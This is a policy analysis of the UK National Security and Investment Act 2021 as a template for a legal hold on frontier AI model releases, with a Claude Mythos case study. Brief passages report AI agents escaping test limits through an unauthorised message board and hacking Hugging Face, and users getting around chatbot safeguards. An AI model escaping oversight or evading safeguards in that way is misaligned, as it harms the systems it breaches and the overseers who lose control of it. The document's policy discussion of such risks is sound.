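| Agreed extension | Is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a risk has arisen or would arise | Whether a decision on a final order requires the time |
| Final order | Is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a risk has arisen or would arise | Whether the order is necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk |

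The balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil cases, means more likely than not. At the start, the minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that there may be a risk, but by the end must conclude that there probably is one, or would be if the deal went ahead.

But the minister does not have to conclude that harm is likely. Suppose experts agree that a deal creates a one-in-twenty chance of sabotage at a power station. Sabotage is improbable, but the risk is well established, and on the Act's wording that could support a final order. The same reasoning would matter for AI models, because testers might show convincingly that a model gives useful help to people attempting cyberattacks without being able to show that anyone will probably use it that way.

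If the minister cannot reach this conclusion by the deadline, he or she must issue a final notification, which clears the deal. The minister can therefore delay a deal for months on suspicion alone, but cannot block it permanently. An AI regulator bound by the same standard would have to allow a model's release if tests could neither establish a dangerous ability nor rule one out. The outcome could therefore depend on the quality of the tests.

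### Final orders, and what "necessary and proportionate" adds

Before making a final order, the minister must consider any representations from the parties. The order can impose the same kinds of requirements as an interim order, so it can block a deal, force a sale, or let the deal go ahead on conditions, perhaps with an appointed person to check compliance. The minister must state reasons and publish a summary, but can leave out anything that would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. With the Treasury's consent, the minister can also give the affected company financial help, such as a loan or guarantee.

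After finding a risk, the minister may impose a requirement only if they reasonably consider it necessary and proportionate for preventing, remedying or reducing that risk. In the FTDI case, officials first worried that the owner would transfer British chip technology to China. Three months after asking the parties to respond to that concern, they raised another, that the owner could use its control of FTDI to disrupt critical infrastructure containing the company's products.

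The officials still regarded both as risks, but advised that a final order to address the technology transfer would be neither necessary nor proportionate. They recommended making FTDI Holding sell its whole stake solely because of the infrastructure risk. The Treasury dissented, but the minister accepted the recommendation. His order required a plan for the sale and provided for one trustee to monitor compliance and another to handle the sale itself.

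FTDI Holding had proposed milder measures. When it challenged the order, the High Court applied a test of proportionality from human rights law, which asks four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a person's rights?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the effects on the people who bear them?

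The third question was the hardest for the government. The court accepted that conditions on how FTDI was run would have reduced the risk, but also accepted the minister's view that they would have reduced it by less than a sale would. The minister therefore had to choose the milder measure only if it would have worked as well as a sale.

Someone reviewing an AI model would have more options between a full release and none. The developer could offer the model only to vetted customers, or as a public service without publishing the weights. A regulator bound by the same test would have to explain why such limits were not enough before it blocked the release. But the FTDI reasoning suggests that a complete bar could still be proportionate if nothing less would provide the level of safety the regulator wanted.

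### Changing or lifting an order

Under section 27, the minister must keep every interim and final order under review and may vary or revoke it. Anyone who has to comply with an order can ask for a change, and the minister must consider the request as soon as practicable. For a final order, the minister can decline to consider a request if circumstances have not materially changed since the order was made or last varied, or since the same person last asked. The minister must publish a notice when varying or revoking a final order.

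These orders can last for years. Section 26 sets no maximum length, so a final order continues until its own end date, if it has one, or until the minister revokes it. Its practical effects can also take a long time to resolve. According to *UK investment screening*, a review by another law firm, BCLP, the FTDI matter ended on 1 July 2026 with conditional approval for a different company, Willow Vision Limited. That was more than four and a half years after FTDI Holding bought its stake.

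The power to vary an order would help both the developer of an AI model and the regulator. A developer that had strengthened its safeguards could cite this as a material change and ask to release the model more widely. The regulator could tighten the conditions if users found a way around them.

A clearance is much harder to change, because the Act allows only one call-in per trigger event unless false or misleading information affected the decision. That certainty is useful to a buyer of shares but would be much less suitable for AI. If testers using better methods found a serious danger a month after a model was cleared, a regulator with the Act's powers could not reopen the case, even if the developer was still running the model as a service and could quickly switch it off.

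## How the Act defines artificial intelligence, and whether a model release is already covered

Anyone buying control of an AI company needs advance clearance only if the company's work in the UK fits a definition that ministers wrote in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. That definition fits developers of general-purpose models awkwardly. The Act also gives the minister a power over assets, including software and know-how, and this power comes closer to covering a model release.

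### The AI schedule

Each sensitive sector has its own schedule in the sector regulations, the UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). Schedule 3 defines artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to do all of the following in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive an environment through data
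- interpret data by automated processing that its designers meant to approximate cognitive abilities
- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

The schedule lists nine cognitive abilities, including communication, planning and abstract thinking. A large language model probably meets the definition. It takes in text and often images, processes them in a way that imitates reasoning, and predicts what should come next. It probably also has a "specific objective", because the developer trains it towards a measurable goal and each user then gives it another, although the phrase is an odd description of a model that people use for thousands of different things.

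Making AI does not by itself put a company in the sector. The company must do research into AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The UK government's regulations define development to include every stage before production, such as design and prototype testing (regulation 3). The artificial intelligence sector includes a British firm that trains cameras to read number plates, but not one that uses similar techniques to compose music.

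In November 2023, the UK government's *Call for Evidence* on the Act explained that the schedule deliberately covers companies that do not think of themselves as AI companies. Much of this breadth comes from the tracking purpose, because a lot of ordinary software identifies objects or events. Some businesses complained that the schedule covers too much. The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024), a statutory review of the regulations, records suggestions that ministers narrow the schedule's coverage of AI in farming and medical diagnosis.

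### Are general-purpose developers in the sector?

A general-purpose model may be able to recognise a face, steer a robot and find a flaw in a computer program, even if its developer did not build it specifically for any of these uses. Whether the developer is in the sector depends on what it means to develop AI "for" a purpose. The natural reading is that the company's own aims count. A developer with a British team working on ways to defend networks with its models is probably in the sector. A developer that sells only a general chatbot could argue that it is outside the sector, even if some customers use the chatbot to track people.

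The schedule also defines cyber security as the activities needed to protect networks, their users and others from cyber threats. A company therefore falls within the sector if it works on protection against cyber threats, but not merely because its model can carry out attacks. If a hold on model releases used this definition, it would cover a company making tools to repair software but might miss one whose general-purpose model turned out to be very good at breaking into other people's systems.

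In a 2023 consultation paper, the government said that generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text, images or code, was "currently not in scope", and asked whether to add it. Inside Global Tech's *UK Government Consults on Amending Mandatory Filing Obligations for AI Acquisitions* (2024), a legal blog post, described the government's position as "not currently directly in scope". The word "directly" fits the regulations better, because they contain no exception for generative AI and a consultation paper cannot add one. A company that develops a generative model for cyber security would therefore seem to be covered.

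Some respondents wanted ministers to add generative AI, and the 2024 review concluded that AI was one of the areas where the regulations might be missing risky deals, but it did not find that AI deals were especially worrying as a group. Up to March 2024, the government had reviewed 214 mandatory notifications and validation applications involving AI and called in 11 of them, or 5.1%, compared with 4.9% across all sectors and 15.2% for advanced robotics.

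### The 2025 proposals and the 2026 response

On 22 July 2025 the government opened a 12-week consultation on new sector definitions. It proposed to leave companies that only use "off the shelf" AI in their internal processes out of the AI definition. It also proposed to add the development of AI systems that results in technology unavailable to consumers, new or improved AI capabilities, or faster computation.

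The second proposal would have described a frontier developer much better than the 2021 wording does, because such a company exists to improve the capabilities of AI, whatever its customers want the model for.

The UK government's response of 12 March, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), reports 25 replies on the AI schedule. Most respondents welcomed the changes, but some thought the draft would still cover routine, harmless business. In particular, they wanted Condition A, which covered functional changes to AI systems, to exclude minor changes. They also suggested limiting Condition B, which covered testing, to sensitive work such as safety and security tests of frontier models. Some asked for numerical thresholds based on computing power.

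The government agreed to narrow the draft to exclude companies that use AI for routine business activities or under licence from someone else, along with certain modifications and tests that businesses carry out when deploying AI. Condition A will cover only companies that create or modify the AI systems themselves. The government also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing bear on national security. It did not list computing thresholds among the changes.

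How much difference this will make is unclear. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the government's estimate for the whole package ranged from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer. The press release accompanying the government's response, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, said that officials were still working on the precise definition of AI and that the existing rules would stay in force until new regulations replaced them.

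Ministers intended to lay those regulations before Parliament later in 2026. On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank RUSI, still described the changes as "subject to secondary legislation", so the 2021 wording appears to remain the law. The March response creates no separate category for general-purpose models and mentions frontier models only when reporting what respondents said about testing. If the final text keeps the focus on companies that create or modify AI, it should cover the developers of such models more clearly than the present schedule does.

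A hold on model releases would need a similar distinction between making a model and using one. But however ministers amend the schedule, it only determines which companies a buyer needs clearance to acquire, not what those companies may do with their models.

### What counts as control of an asset

Under section 5 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a trigger event takes place when someone gains control of an entity, such as a company, or of a qualifying asset. Section 7 defines qualifying assets as land, movable property, and ideas, information or techniques with "industrial, commercial or other economic value". Its examples of the last group include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software.

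Model weights are not on the list, but the list only gives examples. Weights are information, and companies spend very large sums to produce them, so a developer would struggle to argue that they have no economic value.

An intangible asset also qualifies only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or with the supply of goods or services to people there. Model weights on a server in Texas could qualify if the developer uses them to serve customers in the UK.

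The Act defines control over an asset much more broadly than everyday usage does. Under section 9, a person gains control by acquiring a right or interest in or relating to the asset that enables them to use it, to use it more than before, or to direct how others use it. Use includes altering, exploiting or destroying the asset. The right does not have to be exclusive, and the owner does not have to give anything up. On this wording, a company with a one-month licence to run a program on its own computers has gained control of the program.

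Section 11 exempts individuals who acquire an asset wholly or mainly for purposes outside their trade, business or craft, but gives businesses no such exemption. Without it, buying a word processor to write letters at home could be a trigger event. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 11* (2020), a record of the Bill's committee stage, the minister Nadhim Zahawi describes these as acquisitions "which would otherwise be trigger events". That supports a wide reading of section 9, since Parliament would hardly need to exempt ordinary purchases if the section didn't cover them.

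The exemption does not apply to land or to items on certain export control lists, which cover goods such as military equipment and technology with both civilian and military uses. Ministers can change these limits by regulations. They can also specify other circumstances in which nobody counts as gaining control of an asset, so they could remove everyday software contracts from the Act's scope.

A good share of the deals that worry the government are asset deals, which nobody has to notify. According to the UK government's review, 24 of the 37 voluntary notifications that the government had called in by March 2024 concerned assets, as did nine of the 14 deals that officials found themselves and called in. RUSI reports that the only deal the minister prohibited in 2025–26 was also an asset deal, a Chinese-backed acquisition from the British company Versarien.

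### The Manchester licence

The first deal that the government blocked under the Act was a technology licence, not the purchase of a company. The University of Manchester had agreed to license the intellectual property in two vision sensors it had developed, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. DWF's *National security concerns lead to UK's first NSI Act acquisition block* (2022), a law firm's note, describes the sensors as low-power and high-speed. According to Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022), the university told the Financial Times that it had voluntarily referred the agreement to the government.

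The business secretary prohibited the deal on 20 July 2022. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states that the licence would have let the company use the technology to develop, test, manufacture and sell products. It treats granting the licence as a trigger event under section 9, although the university would have kept ownership. The minister reasoned that the technology had civilian and military uses, that it might help someone build "defence or technological capabilities", and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the company.

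The published reasons mostly concern what the technology could do, and include no allegation that the company planned to misuse it. A minister worried about an AI model could reason similarly, at least where one identifiable organisation was about to receive it.

The order bound the university as well as the company. The minister varied it in January 2023. According to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), the change clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and allowed it to share the technology in certain circumstances with the minister's agreement. This suggests that the original order had restricted sharing with others besides the Chinese company, which would make sense, because the company could otherwise have obtained the technology from a third party. A review of a single licence can therefore end with the owner needing ministerial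 permission to pass its technology to anyone else.

### Four ways to pass on a model

Suppose Larkmoor, a fictional developer in Bristol, has trained a frontier model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Its directors are considering four ways to profit from the model or publicise it.

| What Larkmoor does | Who might gain control | Is there a duty to notify? | Could the minister call it in? |
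|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 60% of its shares | The investor | Yes, if its work fits Schedule 3 | Yes |
| Licenses the weights exclusively to one firm | The firm | No | Yes |
| Sells businesses online access | Each customer, arguably | No | Untested |
| Publishes the weights | Each business that downloads them, arguably | No | Untested for a known recipient, probably not for publication as such |

Parliament designed the Act for cases like the share sale. The investor would cross the notification thresholds, so it would need clearance before buying if Larkmoor did AI work in Britain for a listed purpose. If Larkmoor's work fell outside the schedule, the minister could still call the sale in. The minister could also call in a similar sale of shares in an American developer that served British customers, because section 7 covers foreign companies that supply goods or services to people in the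 UK.

The minister could then impose conditions on what the new owner did with the model, provided the conditions addressed a risk arising from the change of ownership. But the duty to wait for clearance applies only to the purchase of the shares, so Larkmoor could launch the model to the public while the investor waited, unless the minister called the sale in and made an interim order against the launch to protect the review. If Larkmoor never looked for a buyer, the minister would have no sale to review.

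The exclusive licence closely resembles the Manchester case. Larkmoor would give one firm a right to use valuable information, which would let the firm run or alter the model. Licensing the model to five firms would create a separate trigger event for each. Exclusivity might affect how serious the risk was, but section 9 does not require an exclusive licence.

The minister might act too late. Neither side has to notify the government, so Larkmoor could hand over the weights on the day it signed the contract. The minister could call the deal in afterwards and order the firm to delete its copy, but could not easily check that no other copy existed. If officials heard of the licence beforehand, the minister could call it in and order both sides to wait.

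It is harder to say whether the Act covers paid access, where Larkmoor would keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. On a literal reading of section 9, each customer acquires a contractual right relating to the model and can use it as a result. The case is stronger if the customer has a right to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), because use includes alteration. Larkmoor would reply that its customers buy a service and never receive the asset, just as a train passenger has a right to travel but no control of the train. Section 9 does not settle the point, and no court appears to have decided it.

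Even if the minister won that argument, the power would be poorly suited to stopping a launch. The minister has to send the call-in notice to the acquirer, and before a public launch nobody knows who most of the customers will be. The minister would also need to suspect that a particular customer's access might create a risk. The power could work if Larkmoor planned to give early access to ten named companies and one of them had links to a hostile intelligence service, but it would work much less well if the minister objected to no particular customer and thought the model too dangerous to sell at all.

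Open-weight publication has the same problem on a larger scale. Developers normally publish weights with a licence that lets anyone use them, so every business that downloads them arguably acquires a right and gains control of the asset. Most hobbyists would fall under the exemption for individuals, unless the weights were on one of the export control lists. A thief could use the weights but would have acquired no right to do so, which suggests that a theft or leak would not be a trigger event.

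The minister might try to stop publication by calling in one expected download, say by a foreign arms manufacturer, and ordering Larkmoor to keep the weights private during the review. The Manchester variation gives this some support, because it suggests that an order about one recipient can restrict sharing with others. But the university had signed an agreement with that recipient, whereas Larkmoor would have no agreement with the arms manufacturer and might not know it was interested. A court could well conclude that the minister was using a power over acquisitions to regulate publishing, which Parliament had not authorised.

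Ministers could use their power to extend the notification duty to assets, and require buyers and licensees to notify before gaining control of frontier model weights. Exclusive licences would then face the same compulsory wait as company takeovers. The change would do little about open weights, because the acquirer is the one who must notify and who commits the offence by failing to. Larkmoor could publish its weights without notifying anyone or committing the offence, while every business that downloaded them might first need the minister's approval.

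## The case for holding releases until they are cleared

The Act lets a minister review a transfer of technology to a known recipient, but gives no clear power to stop a developer from offering a model to everyone. That power would require new legislation, which would have to place the duty to notify on the developer instead of the recipient.

### What the Commons committee wants

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, that the government should be given a statutory right to examine models and a power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, and it wants developers to produce evidence of safety before a release.

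Access, evidence and a power to halt would each be weak without the others. With access alone, testers can only warn, as AISI does now. An authority that can halt a launch but can't examine the model has to rely on the developer's account of it. And evidence obtained after the launch is too late if the developer has already published the weights.

The committee also found that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Until somebody does, a developer cannot know how much evidence is enough, and a cautious official could keep asking for more. The committee says decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

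Its reasons are partly economic. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth over the next decade, and argues that this will not happen unless people trust the technology. Recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. This is a better argument for safeguards in general than for a hold, because a hold that kept British firms waiting for the best models would slow the adoption the committee wants.

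Others want related powers. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI Bill and a single regulator. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues for mandatory testing before deployment and a regulator that can enforce it.

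Ritchie argues for regulating the model itself as well as its uses, because only the developer can put some safeguards in place. If the government wants a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, it needs to ask the few companies that build such models, since the thousands of businesses that use them cannot change them. Ritchie compares this to cars, where the law regulates both how people drive and whether the manufacturer fits seatbelts.

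### Some releases are permanent

A hold is most valuable when an order made after release would achieve least. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, for example, no later order can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that one frontier model in 200 would cause £10 billion of harm in Britain, and that a review before release would catch half of these. Each review of a model whose weights will be published would then prevent, on average, 1/200 × 1/2 × £10 billion = £25 million of harm. The hold is worthwhile if delaying an average model costs less than that.

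Now suppose the developer plans to keep the model on its own computers, and an order soon after launch could still prevent four-fifths of the harm. The hold then adds protection only against the remaining £2 billion. It might still be worthwhile, but its average benefit falls by four-fifths, to £5 million a review.

Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about a hold often disagree about the size of the worst case. If the harm were £1 trillion instead of £10 billion, the benefit of a hold would be a hundred times larger, and a delay of several months could look worthwhile. Ritchie reasons this way when arguing that even a 1% chance of ending civilisation would be unconscionably high.

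A service may do permanent harm before its developer switches it off, because users keep whatever they obtained from it, such as working attack code or data stolen with its help. Ritchie adds that defenders cannot always catch up. Someone trying to make a deadly virus can fail and try again, whereas a vaccine that arrives late leaves many people unprotected. For dangers like these, a week of public access might matter a good deal, which is an argument for holding some hosted models too.

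### Developers set their own thresholds

At present each developer decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs special treatment, and whether a given model has reached that point. In September the Business Committee invited four leading developers to give evidence on AI security in October. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), lists a possible question about whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing or the law should require it.

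The objection to self-assessment applies even to honest developers, because a company that launches early gains customers and revenue, while much of the damage from a bad launch would fall on other people. Ritchie compares this to banking before 2008 and quotes the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk of xAI has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. These are guesses about AI as a whole, so they are little help in judging whether a particular model is safe to release. But they show that people can believe the risk is very large and still build the technology, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

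Former employees have made a similar complaint. Koopman (2026) covered the committee's 13 October hearing in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. According to the committee's own account, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who testified had left over safety concerns. They are not a fair sample of staff, but they know more than most outsiders about how these companies make decisions.

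Voluntary testing leaves developers in charge, because they choose whether to take part. In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment, despite the agreement at the previous year's summit. Ritchie expects developers to have less incentive to cooperate as models become more dangerous. If AISI warns a developer of a serious new risk and the developer launches anyway, a later claimant could use the warning to show negligence, so the developer might prefer not to ask for testing.

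A careful developer might welcome a hold. If it delays a launch alone, its competitors can take its customers, but a hold on all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories now thought intervention was needed because they were worried about the pace of development. He did not say that any of them had asked for a hold. His own four principles include human control and independent verification, but no duty to wait for clearance.

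Whether a review stops a harmful release depends on what reviewers look for, as the case of xAI's chatbot Grok shows. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons exchange in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release testing of models had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A compulsory review could have stopped that launch only if the law had required reviewers to consider this kind of harm. A review limited to cyberattacks and biological weapons might have cleared Grok.

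### A bar that does not depend on officials noticing

The committee wants a power to halt deployment. Such a power is weaker than a hold if officials have to use it separately for each model, because when they do nothing, the developer can release a model that a hold would have blocked.

To halt a dangerous launch, officials would have to do four things before a date that the developer chooses:

1. Learn that the launch is coming
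2. Get access to the model
3. Find the danger
4. Issue the order

Suppose they complete each of the four steps in time nine times out of ten, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. They would then stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of dangerous launches. Under a hold with no expiry date, slowness at any step only delays the launch. The hold would fail mainly when they examine the model and miss the danger. If that happens one time in ten, the hold stops 90% of dangerous launches.

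Requiring clearance before release also gives developers a reason to tell officials early and supply a complete file, as the Act does for buyers in the listed sectors. If officials only had the power to halt a release, developers would do best to tell them as late as possible.

This argument is stronger if officials are falling behind. In the transcript that Byrne published, the Prime Minister quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though AISI described itself as "highly uncertain". If the warning is right, officials will miss more over time. But they will also need longer to examine each model, so a rule that makes everyone wait for them will delay releases for longer.

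Even a well-run hold would miss dangers that appear only in use. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes testing before deployment as necessary but not sufficient, and reports that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch despite thorough testing. A hold would therefore need to be paired with a power to act after release.

The other is a danger that arises inside the developer. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and had then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to ask, but a bar on release would not have prevented it, because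 the agents did the damage during a test. The business committee treats controls on internal use as a separate gap.

### Turning the Act into a hold

Ritchie does not mention the Act, and the adaptation set out here is an illustration built from the Act's own provisions, not anyone's published proposal. Most of those provisions have a plausible counterpart:

| In the Act | In a hold on releases |
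|---|---|
| Notifiable acquisition | Notifiable release |
| List of sensitive sectors | Capability threshold |
| Shareholding steps at 25%, 50% and 75% | Access steps: vetted customers, public service, open weights |
| Screening period | First check of the developer's evidence |
| Call-in and full assessment | Full evaluation of the model |
| Final order with conditions | Staged release |
| Voidness | No obvious counterpart |

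The developer would have to notify the authority before anyone outside the company could use the model. The law would also have to define when an update counts as a new release, because developers change their models often, and better tools can make a model more capable even if its weights stay the same. A sensible rule might require a new notification only when tests showed a material gain in a listed ability.

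Foreign developers raise a further problem. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that the bill cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They also wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could. Under a hold, that might mean a shorter review for a model a trusted foreign authority had already examined.

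**Capability threshold.** A buyer can usually tell from a company's business whether it is in a listed sector, but a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until someone has tested it. A threshold based only on dangerous abilities would therefore be partly circular, because a model might need a review to establish whether it needed one. The Act avoids a similar problem by basing mandatory notification on crude criteria, the company's sector and the size of the stake, which apply before anyone has looked for a risk. A hold could likewise require notification when the computing power used to train a model, or its score on a standard test, exceeds a set level. Those levels would go out of date quickly, and ministers have taken years to revise the Act's definition of AI.

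Under the Act, clearance to buy 30% of a company does not cover raising the stake to 55% later. Likewise, clearance to offer a model to 20 vetted companies need not cover a public launch, and clearance for a public service need not cover publishing the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a similar tiered approach for open-weight models, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risks in context.

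Most models above the threshold would presumably pass the first check, and the authority would call in for full evaluation only those whose results gave grounds for suspicion. The Act and the committee's proposals may differ on what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Under the Act's standard of proof, the model would be released. The proposed requirement for developers to provide evidence of safety before release suggests that the model would be held until its developer had made the case that it was safe. Inconclusive tests are likely to be common, so this choice may matter more than the length of the review.

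The authority could use a conditional order to stage a release, clearing a model for one step of access but not the next. It could vary the order as evidence accumulated, and would ban a release only as a last resort.

### The example of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could strengthen their defences. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

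Ritchie objects to who made these decisions. American executives chose which businesses got early access, after discussions with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. AISI examined the model's dangerous capabilities, but the British government had no formal influence over the plan.

If a hold modelled on the Act had covered releases to anyone in Britain, Project Glasswing would have been the first notifiable release, because giving access to chosen organisations still counts as a release. Anthropic would have had to file its test results and its list of British participants, then wait for clearance. The Act allows 30 working days for screening, so if the filing had been accepted in early April, British defenders might not have had the model until mid- or late May.

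That wait could have done harm. Ritchie credits Mythos with finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and American participants could have been repairing their systems while British banks and hospitals waited for permission. A well-designed hold would therefore need a fast way to give a few trusted organisations access for defensive work.

The authority could easily have justified a full evaluation. AISI reported in December 2026 that Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. The model's practical effect was less clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The authority would have had to decide on similarly mixed evidence, as Anthropic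 did.

It would probably have ended with an order much like Anthropic's own plan, allowing access only to vetted defenders. The order would also have prevented Anthropic from widening access on its own if a competitor had launched something similar, allowed the government to object to particular recipients, and required ministers to give reasons to the public and to Parliament.

Fable 5 would have needed a second clearance. To be sure of an answer before 9 June, Anthropic would have needed the authority to accept its filing by about 24 April, weeks after it announced Mythos. If the authority had then called the model in and used all the time the Act allows without the developer's agreement, the launch could have slipped to late September.

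In return, someone other than Anthropic would have tested the new safeguards before the public could try to get around them. The June launch depended on those safeguards because the underlying model was of the class that Anthropic had withheld in April. An order could also have required Anthropic to keep the safeguards in place and report any serious failure.

Anthropic held back without any law requiring it to, so the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic needed one. It does more to show that staged release is practical, since the company managed it within about two months. A legal hold would have mattered far more if a less cautious developer had reached the same capability first and planned to publish the weights.

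According to Ritchie, the US government blocked non-Americans from using Fable after its release, and Britain had no say in the decision. A British power to hold back releases would not have helped here either, because ministers could have used it to keep Fable out of Britain but not to restore access.

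## The case for reserve powers, and the case for no UK hold

A hold would make every developer above some threshold wait, even though most of their models would probably pass. Some people want a narrower power that ministers could use against a particular dangerous system while other launches went ahead. Others, including the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, oppose a British law altogether. They argue that a country with few frontier developers of its own would lose access to the best models and gain little safety.

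### Stopping one model at a time

The Act already gives the minister a reserve power over deals outside its mandatory rules, which can go ahead unless the minister intervenes. Under an AI version, a minister could delay a model's launch while AISI tested it if they reasonably suspected the model was dangerous. Developers would release all other models as they do now.

Under a reserve power, Parliament would not need to write a capability threshold. The minister could also act against a small, cheap model that a threshold based on computing power would miss.

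A reserve power would let the government enforce something ministers already ask for. In a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." At present, developers decide whether their own controls are adequate and can ignore the minister's request.

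A reserve power would also cause much less delay. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models a year and the authority wants to examine two of them closely, for 75 working days each. A reserve power would cause 2 × 75 = 150 working days of delay. A hold that also delayed every model by 30 working days for a first check would add 40 × 30 = 1,200, bringing the total to 1,350 working days, nine times as much.

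But a reserve power would probably miss more of the dangerous models than a hold would. If officials complete each of the four steps from learning of a launch to issuing an order nine times in ten, they would stop 66% of dangerous launches, compared with 90% under a hold. If developers always gave AISI early access, officials would only have to find the danger and issue the order, and they would stop 81%. If developers gave no access at all, officials would have to rely on rumours and the developer's own account, and might stop almost no dangerous launches.

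The power could discourage developers from volunteering their models for testing, because the results might give officials evidence for an order against them. Ministers would therefore also need a legal right to examine models, much like their power under the Act to issue information notices about takeovers.

### The peers' call for a shutdown power

The closest proposal to a reserve power put to Parliament in 2026 was a "kill switch". *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 3 September that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. He also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres during a national security threat, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national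 security* (Kelly, 2026). He described the powers as a "vital safety net" to stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

The government rejected the call for a "kill switch" within days. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's statement of 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government also argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone else developed a similar one, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

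Some people who are very worried about AI agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought that a single country's off switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure their systems run on cooperated, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

The government's objection is much stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal abroad can use a model to attack a British hospital even if nobody sells it in Britain. Blocking the model in Britain wouldn't prevent the attack, and might deprive the hospital of a good defence. But if the danger is that an AI agent working inside the hospital starts deleting patient records, keeping the agent out of British hospitals would protect British patients even if every other country kept using it. Lord Clement-Jones's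 phrase "runaway system" fits this kind of failure at least as well as an attack from outside.

A shutdown power would also apply later than a hold, because it deals with systems that are already running. The case-by-case power described above would apply before launch, and the peers' reported proposal does not clearly include a power to act that early.

The government could also protect essential services by banning them from buying from risky vendors. In August, before the row over the kill switch, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that it was considering such a ban. If the ban covered AI suppliers, officials could keep a distrusted model out of power stations while everyone else continued to use it. This would be less disruptive than a hold, but it would not stop other customers from misusing the model.

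### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow

The Bill that the peers wanted to amend mainly protects organisations that the public relies on. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would toughen the cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

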